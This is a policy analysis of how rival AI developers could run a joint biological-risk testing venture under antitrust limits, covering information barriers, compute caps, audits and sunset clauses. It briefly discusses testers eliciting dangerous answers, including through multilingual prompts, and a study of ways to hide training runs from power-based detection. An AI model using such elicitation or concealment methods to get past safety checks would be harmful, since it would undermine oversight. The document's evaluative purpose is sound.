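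The ban on training is stricter than some proposals. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes jointly building models for safety tests. The draft excludes this because a team that can train a good test model has most of the skills needed to train a product.

An information rule would accompany the clause:

1. An independent tester holds the questions and has access to the models. The parents do not see each other's models or their answers.
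2. The tester gives detailed results only to the developer of the model.
3. The tester may explain how it obtained a dangerous answer only as far as the developer needs to know in order to block it.
4. Nobody may use test questions or answers to make a model more capable.
5. The venture's staff and the tester may not pass on release dates, customers' names, training methods or computing plans.
6. The venture's staff may not work on a parent's models until twelve months after they leave.
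7. An outside lawyer and a technical reviewer, both independent of the parents, decide doubtful cases and record their reasons.

The second item would keep the parents from hearing about each other's near-misses through the venture, although learning from them was one reason to cooperate. They could still send each other warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, with sensitive details removed.

Suppose one parent asks the venture to translate its questions into ten more languages, because a model that refuses a request in English might answer it in Swahili. The draft permits this because the work consists of writing tests on the agreed subject, and no parent learns anything about another's model. Bucknall and colleagues regard multilingual testing as an especially good reason to cooperate, since few organisations have all the necessary language skills.

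A second parent then proposes that none of the three release a model that scores above 70 until they have all found a way to block the dangerous answers. The draft forbids this, however good the reason, because the parents would be using the score to decide when each could release its model. A court might also condemn the agreed pause as a restriction of output. Each parent could still adopt a limit of 70 on its own and announce it publicly, as long as it had not arranged this with the others.

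The third request is harder. The tester finds that a model's score rises from 30 to 60 when the model can use certain laboratory software and check its own work. The model's developer asks for the exact set-up to check whether its safeguards still hold. The scope clause covers the request, and the developer needs the information. But the same set-up would probably make the model better at ordinary biological research, a capability the developer could sell.

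The reviewer could ask the tester to try out the developer's safeguards itself and report only the failures. That would reveal less, but it would slow the repair, and a capable engineer might still reconstruct the method from the failures. Giving the set-up to all three parents would prevent any one of them from gaining an advantage, but it would make all their models more capable. If the danger is urgent, the best choice is probably to give the set-up only to the developer's safety team and forbid its use in products, though the ban would be hard to enforce.

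No wording would settle such a case in advance. Commissioner Bailey objected in 1984 that GM and Toyota would be the first to decide which exchanges were "necessary", and the draft's test of what a developer "needs to know" is equally vague. But under the draft, someone independent of the parent companies would decide before the information was shared.

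## What could be capped in an AI venture, and how long would the cap mean anything?

An AI venture could cap the number of chips it uses and set a much lower cap on the computing it puts into any one model. These limits could probably keep the biology-test venture from training a frontier model during its 24 months. They would not stop its staff from discovering techniques that the parents could use on their own chips. Over twelve years, the term GM and Toyota planned, better training methods would probably let a venture under the same limits build a model as capable as today's best.

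### Why a cap on units does not carry over from cars

The FTC's cap meant that GM still needed small cars from elsewhere, because every extra car takes materials, labour and time to make. Software isn't scarce in this way. Once the venture has written its biology tests, each parent needs only one copy, which it can run on as many models as it likes. With three parents, a cap of three copies would restrain nobody and a cap of two would shut one parent out.

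Running a model does cost money, because each answer uses chips. The venture could therefore cap use instead of copies, but a cap measured in money would loosen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result from frontier models had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a fixed budget for running models would buy 25 to 100 times as much after two years.

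### Six possible caps

| What the venture caps | What this restrains | How the parents could evade it | Effect on the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How fast the venture can compute | Use faster chips, or do the work on their own | Small, if the limit suits the tests |
| Training compute per model | The size of model it can train | Train in stages, or learn from a larger model's answers | Small, because tests need little training |
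| Spending | Chips, staff and data together | Lend staff or computing without charge | Experts and chips compete for the same money |
| Staff | How many people work with rivals | Use contractors or AI agents | Could leave too few biologists |
| Number of models tested | The flow of information about the parents' models | Call several versions one model | Severe: some versions go untested |
| Use of the finished tests | How far the parents rely on them | Copy the questions into their own tests | Severe, if it prevents retesting |

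The parents could easily evade any cap on the venture's inputs by using their own resources. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip. If OpenAI were a parent and used all that capacity, it could do the venture's two years of computing in about ten hours. The contract would therefore have to forbid the parents from doing the venture's work on their own chips, except to run the models under test.

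A cap on chips should also account for their speed, or the venture could gain computing power without exceeding the cap by replacing old chips with faster ones. Stating the limit in H100-equivalents would solve this, although the unit is rough for a venture that mostly runs models rather than training them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a fair comparison of hardware for running models has to include memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

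Accountants could easily check a spending cap, but the cap would loosen as computing gets cheaper and better methods need less of it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the same money would buy 4.5 times as much effective computing after one year and about 20 times as much after two.

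AI agents are weakening the link between a team's size and how much work it does. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A cap on staff would still limit how many people could carry knowledge back to the parent companies, so it is more useful for limiting spillover than output.

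Capping the number of models tested would do the most damage to safety, because developers often update their models and an update can change what a model will do. The contract would also need to define "model". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Under that definition the parents could test any number of variants, but if every variant counted separately, the cap might leave the most dangerous one untested.

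A limit on use comes closest to what the FTC wanted in 1984. For example, the joint tests could supply at most half of the evidence each parent uses to assess biological risk. Each parent would then need testers of its own, but could run the joint tests as often as it liked. "Half" would be hard to measure, since a parent could satisfy the rule by adding many trivial tests of its own.

### What could 1,000 chips train?

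In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for training compute:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* the most operations a chip can do per second, and *U* the share of that maximum it achieves. The venture has 1,000 chips and 24 months, or about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 40 per cent utilisation is a reasonable assumption for training:

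1,000 × (6.3 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many well-known models, which gives a sense of what this total could buy.

| Model or legal threshold | Operations | Time on the venture's 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU criterion for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 3 days |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 9½ months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 20 months |
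| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 36 years |
| Grok 4 (2025), the largest known run in mid-2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years |

The GPT-4 figure is imprecise because OpenAI has not published one. The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI. Some developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it.

A thousand chips are therefore far too few to repeat the largest training runs, but they could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, using more than twice the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. So a cap on chips needs a second cap on any single training run. A cap on total operations also needs a cap on chips, because otherwise the venture could wait until its last month, rent 100,000 chips and use the entire allowance in about a week.

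A limit of 10²³ operations per model would be 0.4 per cent of the venture's total. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the same figure as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose.

This limit would leave enough computation for testing. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. With 10²³ operations, the venture could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on about 40 billion further tokens, probably far more than testers need to draw out a hidden ability.

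Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it. Suppose the testers ask that model 10,000 questions, 100 times each, and every answer is 10,000 tokens long. That would take about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which 1,000 chips could do in a day, or 100 chips in ten days, even at 10 per cent utilisation. The venture could therefore manage with a much lower cap on chips, unless its tests have AI agents work for days at a time.

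The parents could get round a limit per run by stopping just below it, saving the model and continuing its training in a new run. The limit should therefore cover all the training that the venture has given a model and any earlier versions of it. The Commission's guidelines take a similar approach when a developer combines existing models. However, they do not count the compute used to train a larger model whose answers the new one learns from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it learned from, with 3 per cent of that model's training compute. In the biology-test venture, the ban on using test answers to make models more capable would have to prevent this kind of training.

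Neither cap would keep the venture from inventing better training methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. About half would have been possible with eight H100s. If requirements kept rising on the trend he found, the median innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, so a venture with a thousand of these chips could still produce about half of that year's innovations.

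His count covers only successful, published experiments, and the failures before them must have used more. But researchers with fewer chips would probably waste less. The parents could apply a method found on the venture's chips to their own much larger fleets, so only the scope clause and the information barriers offer much protection against this kind of joint advance.

### How quickly does the cap loosen?

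Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or training data, reduces the computing developers need to reach the same result. If that amount halves every eight months, it halves three times in 24 months, and a developer at a fixed computing cap can then do what would have taken 2³, or 8, times as much computing at the start. Over 12 years it would halve 18 times, and 2¹⁸ is about 260,000. A single H100 could then match Grok 3's training in about 51 days. These figures assume a constant rate, and no one knows whether it could last that long.

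The eight-month figure comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more exact estimate of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Even within that interval, the gain over 24 months ranges from about 3 to 40 times.

Newer estimates are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at 1.6 times a year if the amount of data and model size stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

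| Estimate | Fall in computing needed each year | Gain after 24 months | Gain after twelve years | Best single run in the 24 months, in operations at the starting efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 2.6× | 280× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8× | 8× | 260,000× | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| International AI Safety Report, upper end | 6× | 36× | 2 billion× | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 100× | 1 trillion× | 2 × 10²⁶ |
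| MIRI | 60× | 3,600× | 2 × 10²¹× | 4 × 10²⁷ |

The last column reflects that the venture cannot do all its training on the final day. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year and a run keeps the methods it started with, the venture would get the most capable model by waiting and then training for its last 1/ln *r* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is the last five months if *r* is 10, but if *r* is 1.6 the venture would do best to start at once.

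On these assumptions, the venture could match a training run of Grok 4's size only if the computing needed fell by a factor of about 17 or more each year. That is faster than Epoch AI's best guess but well inside its interval. Methods have also improved since Grok 4's release in 2025, so the real margin is smaller.

The twelve-year column mainly shows how little anyone can say about such a long period. At a rate of 10 times a year, one chip could repeat Grok 3's training in about a second, which is hard to believe. But even the slowest rate in the table makes the cap 280 times looser over that period.

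Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gundlach holds data constant, while Epoch AI thinks better data may explain most of the gains. MIRI looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, then combines the trends using subjective weights. Some of these models' efficiency may come from larger models they learned from, and a developer can also train a model to do well on benchmarks without making it equally useful elsewhere.

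The gains also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold improvement in small experiments, while an earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. They attribute much of the difference to a few methods that help large models more than small ones. The gain from one modern design over an older one rose from 6-fold to 26-fold as the experiments grew 30-fold. If this pattern holds, a low limit on each run would loosen more slowly than the table implies. The experiments were tiny, though, and the estimates for realistic models extend the trend across a 100,000-fold range.

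All these rates describe past improvements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI could speed up future improvements by taking over much of the research that produces them.

### How have legal thresholds aged?

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

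By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice also asked for an increase, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). The Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) listed the original threshold as still in force that September.

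Technical change can justify either raising or lowering the threshold. As developers spend more on training, ordinary models pass it, which is a reason to raise it. As methods improve, smaller training runs produce dangerous models, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would then have to lower it. A Commission spokesperson quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models had probably passed the threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computing power.

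The right direction to move a threshold depends on its purpose, and the same is true of the venture's cap. The venture's total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations is a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute. The International AI Safety Report says the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the venture's total would be one five-hundredth of the largest run after two years, and the parents would find it even harder to train a leading model together. A fixed cap could therefore keep the venture well behind the frontier long after it had stopped preventing the venture from training a model as dangerous as today's.

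### Could the cap adjust itself?

An indexed cap changes by a formula written in advance. To offset progress of 3 times a year, a cap of 1,000 chips would fall to about 110 after 24 months. It would fall to about 390 if progress were 1.6 times a year, and to 10 if it were 10 times a year. The parents would have to choose a rate even though experts disagree this much, and a cap of 10 chips could stop the tests altogether.

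It would be safer to keep the limit on chips fixed and index only the limit on training. Even if the training limit fell tenfold each year, it would still be 10²¹ operations after 24 months, enough to train a model of Llama's size on about 400 million tokens.

A cap on measured capability would not require a forecast of algorithmic progress. The contract could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. A ceiling of 150 would make little sense because the parents' own models would already exceed it. The cap would have to limit how much the venture improved a model.

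Even then, nobody can know the score until training is over. A single score can also hide an important ability. Astra, for example, led in mathematics but trailed Fable in software engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues against using capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because they cannot cover every risk, but supports using them to recalibrate a compute threshold. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that experts did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although it had more pretraining data than any other model.

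With scheduled resets, someone independent of the parent companies would review the cap at fixed intervals. Over six months, the cap would loosen by a factor of 1.7 if it loosened threefold a year, 3.2 if tenfold and 7.7 if sixtyfold. The reviewer could use actual results instead of relying on one forecast. Barnett suggests a shorter cycle for budgets of operations, such as a fresh allowance each month or after each clean audit.

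The EU's experience suggests that the power to revise a number is not enough, since the Commission has had that power throughout. A reset should have a default, such as a limit on training that falls by two thirds each year unless the reviewer sets another figure. This combines a formula with judgement, and if the reviewer delayed, the cap would tighten instead of loosening. Such a default seems the best available method for a 24-month venture.

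### How could anyone check?

The simplest method is for the venture to rent its chips from a cloud company that none of the parents owns. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which a cloud company calculates how much computing each customer used from allocation logs, bills and usage records. The company uses essentially the same formula as the European Commission and reports twice a year. Although the proposal concerns export controls, the same records would show whether the venture had used more than 1,000 chips.

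An auditor could not enforce the limit on each training run by checking only the venture's total compute. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent. The venture's chips can do about 10²⁴ operations in a month, and 30 per cent of that is enough for three training runs of the maximum size. The auditor would therefore need a record of every job, including which model it changed and by how much.

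The auditor also needs to know what to count. The Commission counts computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. It leaves out evaluations and attempts to break a model's safeguards, so the venture could use its definition to limit training without penalising tests. But the definition also leaves out exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it, which is the kind of work that could help the parents most. The cap on chips should therefore cover everything the venture does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly recommends counting rules that are hard to game and do not discourage companies from reducing risks.

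Logs can be false or incomplete, so an auditor can check them against the chips' total activity, a method called compute accounting. If the chips ran for a total of 700,000 hours in a month and the declared jobs used only 600,000, the venture has to explain the other 100,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes measuring the total with sensors outside the chips and rerunning parts of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could use the same method to prove that it had not exceeded a limit. Its declared jobs would have to add up to the full capacity of its data centres, and none could belong to a forbidden run.

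Electricity use offers another check, because many chips training a model in step repeat the same cycle of work, and their power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that an operator had declared as ordinary use of a model, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases.

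They also tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only one worked. An operator who varied the work in each cycle to an extreme degree could hide up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this variation also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

No one has yet tested the method in a real data centre where the operator is trying to evade detection. It also detects only that training is happening, and the venture may legitimately train models for its tests. Someone would still have to inspect the jobs to see whether they were for a test or a product.

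Governments do not yet have better tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing legal regime had an independent technical way to check reported training compute or confirm that developers had disclosed every relevant run. Chips that count their own operations and enforce a limit have only been proposed.

An auditor could probably check 1,000 rented chips with job records and occasional inspections, but the parents' own data centres would be much harder. If the three parents were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, they were together using the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. A run of 10²³ operations would take that much hardware about a minute, so an auditor would have little chance of finding one without an insider's help.

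## How do sunset clauses fare when technology changes quickly?

Sunset clauses usually force someone to decide whether an arrangement should continue, but they often don't lead to updated terms. Congress let the main US law on sharing cyber threat data expire in September 2025 and has since extended it three times without adapting it to AI. A joint venture should be easier to adapt, because a few companies can agree on new terms faster than a legislature can. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, rewrote their October 2025 agreement within six months.

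### Dates, events and reviews

A fixed end date means that whoever wants the arrangement to continue has to make the case for it. The GM-Toyota venture had such a date, but the FTC removed the limit before that date came.

If an arrangement ends with an event rather than on a set date, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence in the earlier Microsoft–OpenAI agreements, someone has to establish that the event has happened. The arrangement continues until then, so a party that benefits from it has a reason to argue that the event has not happened yet.

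Some arrangements continue only if a named person reviews and renews them. For instance, a US public health emergency lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it. Successive secretaries renewed the COVID-19 emergency 13 times, and it ended in May 2023. Other rules require a review but have no expiry date, so they stay in force if the reviewer does nothing.

| Kind of ending | Who must act | What happens if nobody does |
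|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Whoever wants the arrangement to continue | It ends |
| Event | Whoever has the power to declare that the event has happened | It continues |
| Review, with expiry unless renewed | The reviewer | It ends |
| Review without expiry | Whoever wants a change | It continues unchanged |

### The case for temporary laws

The law professor Jacob Gersen set out the main argument for sunsets in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators who face a new risk know little about it, and a permanent law can lock in their first guess. A temporary law lets them act immediately and decide again once they know more. It also means that supporters must later find a majority to renew the law, rather than opponents having to find one to repeal it. Gersen therefore favours a presumption that laws on newly recognised risks should be temporary.

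Sofia Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to innovation in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She argues that an announced end date is itself predictable, although critics say temporary rules leave companies uncertain about the law. She adds that a permanent rule gives poor guidance once technology has made it outdated. The benefits of a temporary rule depend on someone evaluating it before it ends.

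Critics of sunsets also point out that renewal can become routine. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it about 16 times and finally made it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions give interest groups a reason to lobby, and politicians a chance to ask them for money, at every deadline. Interest groups need not spend more in total than they would under a permanent law, since a company should pay less for a two-year favour than for a lasting one, but the lobbying continues with each renewal.

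An approaching end date can also discourage investment. The US tax credit for wind power expired at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003, and in the year after each expiry developers installed at least 70 per cent less new capacity than the year before. Some of that drop came from developers rushing to finish projects before the deadline, so it overstates the investment that was lost.

A useful body can also lapse because of an unrelated dispute. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its session without extending the state's medical board, which licenses doctors. Some senators had used the bill as leverage for other measures, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board.

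Most of the empirical research is on American states, which began passing sunset laws for their own agencies in 1976. In a survey published in 1990, Richard Kearney found that about a third of the 36 states with such laws had since repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took so much time. Texas kept its system, which has a permanent review staff, and has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies. This suggests that sunsets work better when someone has the time and money to do the review. It isn't proof, because a state that takes reviews seriously would probably both hire the staff and close more agencies.

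### Cooperation with a known end

Economists use repeated games to study when rivals will keep an agreement that no court would enforce. Suppose two firms each earn $3 million a month if both keep prices high and $1 million if both cut them. If only one firm cuts its prices, it earns $5 million and the other earns nothing.

If both firms know that they will deal with each other for exactly 24 months, each has a reason to cheat in the last month, when the other can no longer retaliate. Both can foresee this, so neither gains anything by cooperating in month 23. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so each firm has a reason to cheat from the start.

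An uncertain end can prevent this. Let *p* be the chance each month that there will be another month, and suppose that one act of cheating ends cooperation permanently. Continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average, and cheating now is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating if *p* is at least one half.

Real people do not reason all the way back from the end. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), which uses the same payoffs, summarises two regular findings from experiments: people cooperate more at the start of a longer game and less as a known end approaches.

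*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its model, a player decides how consistently to follow a rule such as "cooperate until the other cheats", instead of choosing each move separately. A small lapse from the rule is then about equally likely in any round, so on average about half of the game remains for punishment. Cooperation holds over *H* rounds if

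(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*)

where *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff when both cheat and *T* the payoff from cheating a cooperating partner. In the pricing example, three months would be enough. By this reasoning, a 24-month term would do little to prevent collusion.

Pedro Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), compared known and uncertain endings. Pairs of participants played games with a similar structure for money. In some sessions they knew the number of rounds, and in others a random draw after each round determined whether the game continued. He set the odds so that both kinds of game had the same expected length.

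| Expected number of rounds | Cooperation in round 1, random end | Cooperation in round 1, known end | Cooperation in last round, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 11% |

Players cooperated less when they knew when the game would end, most clearly in the last round. But in the four-round games, more than a third of first-round choices were still cooperative. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* later found that even experienced players often failed to cooperate when they had good reason to, so removing the end date does not guarantee cooperation.

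Unlike these players, who were strangers and could not talk to each other, the parents of a joint venture can talk and still compete after it ends. GM and Toyota would have competed to sell cars whatever happened to their joint plant. A sunset clause therefore makes collusion harder to sustain only if the collusion depends on the venture, for example because one parent could punish another by withdrawing its staff.

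The useful work depends more directly on the venture. In the last months of the biology-test venture, a parent might recall its best biologists or put little effort into documenting the tests. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) examines a possible remedy, in which players put down money they can get back. But deposits can sustain cooperation only where it would have been stable with no end date. They could keep a worthwhile venture going until its last day, but not one that its parents had little reason to join.

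### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is the closest American precedent for a temporary antitrust exemption for AI safety work. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, it allows companies to exchange signs of an attack, defensive measures and related assistance for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. Another section rules out price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges about "future competitive planning". The exemption's scope is therefore fairly tight, but it has no output cap.

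The Act also requires government inspectors to report to Congress every two years on what federal agencies do with the information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent reviews found no sharing of personal information in violation of the Act. This is reassuring about privacy, but the section on these reports does not require inspectors to check whether companies keep to the antitrust limits.

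The Act took effect on 18 December 2015 and expired on 30 September 2025. Its sunset clause keeps the legal protection for anything companies did under the Act before it expired. A company that had shared a warning in August 2025 therefore did not become liable for it in October.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
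| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended for 79 days |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended for 239 days |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended for 72 days |

The November extension of CISA 2015 was part of the law that ended a government shutdown, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry, so it also covered the periods when the act had lapsed.

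Both parties in Congress and the Trump administration supported a long renewal of the Act, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he would accept a renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. As with the Texas medical board, the deadline gave an opponent leverage over a different issue.

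Baker McKenzie's *CISA liability protections terminate* quotes a former Defense Department adviser who predicted that the lapse would make information sharing "almost cease to exist overnight". About a month later, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*. Andersen wanted a ten-year renewal, so he had little reason to play down the harm, though he may have wanted to present his agency's relationships with companies as strong.

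Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, likewise told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is what we would expect if a lapse mainly affects investment. Companies that already had the staff, contracts and habits for sharing kept doing it, but a newcomer would have had to build all this under a law that might soon expire.

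Sharing also remained legal during the lapses. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* advised companies that they could continue but faced more legal risk. Some may have expected the law's protections to be restored retroactively. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models would be more likely to break down during a lapse, because without an exemption it could be illegal per se. The steady sharing in 2025 therefore does not show that developers would keep to such an agreement.

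The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has adapted badly to new technology. The Congressional Research Service says it does not specifically address AI. The February 2026 extension changed only the expiry date, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. Daniel thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what companies need for AI, but wants Congress to add threats such as distillation attacks to them.

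Meanwhile, the government has started new projects that depend on the Act, including Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. In a letter quoted by Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry associations said the project would be "fundamentally at risk" if the Act lapsed. They were lobbying for an extension, but their claim is plausible because the project involves asking companies for the kind of data the Act protects.

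The House of Representatives has passed a fuller update as section 1706 of its annual defence bill. The section would extend the Act through 2035, define AI and revise the procedures for sharing information, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups supported the ten-year extension but that the Senate's version of the bill did not contain one.

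On 5 December 2026 the Act had six days left before it expired, and Congress had agreed on neither the defence bill nor the next funding bill. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* reported that negotiators were working on a stopgap that would last until late March. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. All three earlier extensions came in funding bills, so another stopgap would be the obvious way to prevent a third lapse.

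A ten-year renewal would give companies more certainty, but it would leave the new AI definitions in place until 2035 unless Congress revised them sooner. Daniel suggests a medium-term renewal of the present Act to give Congress time to write better definitions. That seems a sensible compromise, provided Congress uses the time to write them.

### A lapse with a cushion

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Its lapse in 2026 shows how the design of a sunset clause can reduce the effect of a missed deadline.

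Congress extended section 702 of FISA twice in April 2026, by ten days and then by 45, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-What is FISA Section 702*. Members disagreed over whether officials should need a warrant to search data collected under the law for information about Americans. Democrats also objected to the president's choice of acting intelligence director, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Shutt reported in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that this was the first time in nearly two decades that Congress had missed the deadline.

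Collection continued anyway, because Congress had provided that an existing approval would outlast the law. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the current approval runs until March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate still risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). But Senator Chuck Grassley warned that companies might challenge the orders in court and interrupt collection.

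The grace period also weakened the deadline. Five months after the lapse, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still trying to attach a renewal to the defence bill. One supporter hoped to pass it before a new Congress could demand stronger privacy rules. A long grace period protects work in progress but also lets people postpone the review that the sunset clause was supposed to force, so a joint venture needs a shorter one.

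### Emergency cooperation between competitors

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, including emergency preparedness, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find, after consulting the FTC, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Each agreement expires after five years unless the government repeats that finding, but Section 708 itself has no expiry date, unlike much of the rest of the Act.

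This arrangement avoids the main problem of the 2015 cybersecurity law. If one agreement expires, the others continue, and officials can approve a new one without waiting for Congress. But a five-year term can outlast an emergency. A pandemic agreement on medical supplies that took effect in August 2020 could have lasted until August 2025, more than two years after the American emergency ended.

Competition authorities approved other pandemic projects much faster. In March 2020 the FTC and DOJ promised to answer requests about such projects within seven days. The DOJ cleared medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work with the government on supplying protective equipment. In July it told Eli Lilly and five other drug companies that it did not intend to challenge them for sharing information about their capacity to make antibody treatments. The companies were not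 to discuss prices.

These approvals were for the pandemic, an event without a clear end. The European Commission withdrew its temporary guidance on pandemic cooperation in October 2022, seven months before the American health emergency ended. An AI venture meant to last "until the biological risk has passed" would have a harder problem, because nobody expects to be able to say when that has happened.

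The pandemic approvals show that authorities can review narrow projects between competitors within days when they consider them urgent. It is less clear whether the projects stayed narrow, because no systematic study has examined what the companies discussed or how they competed afterwards.

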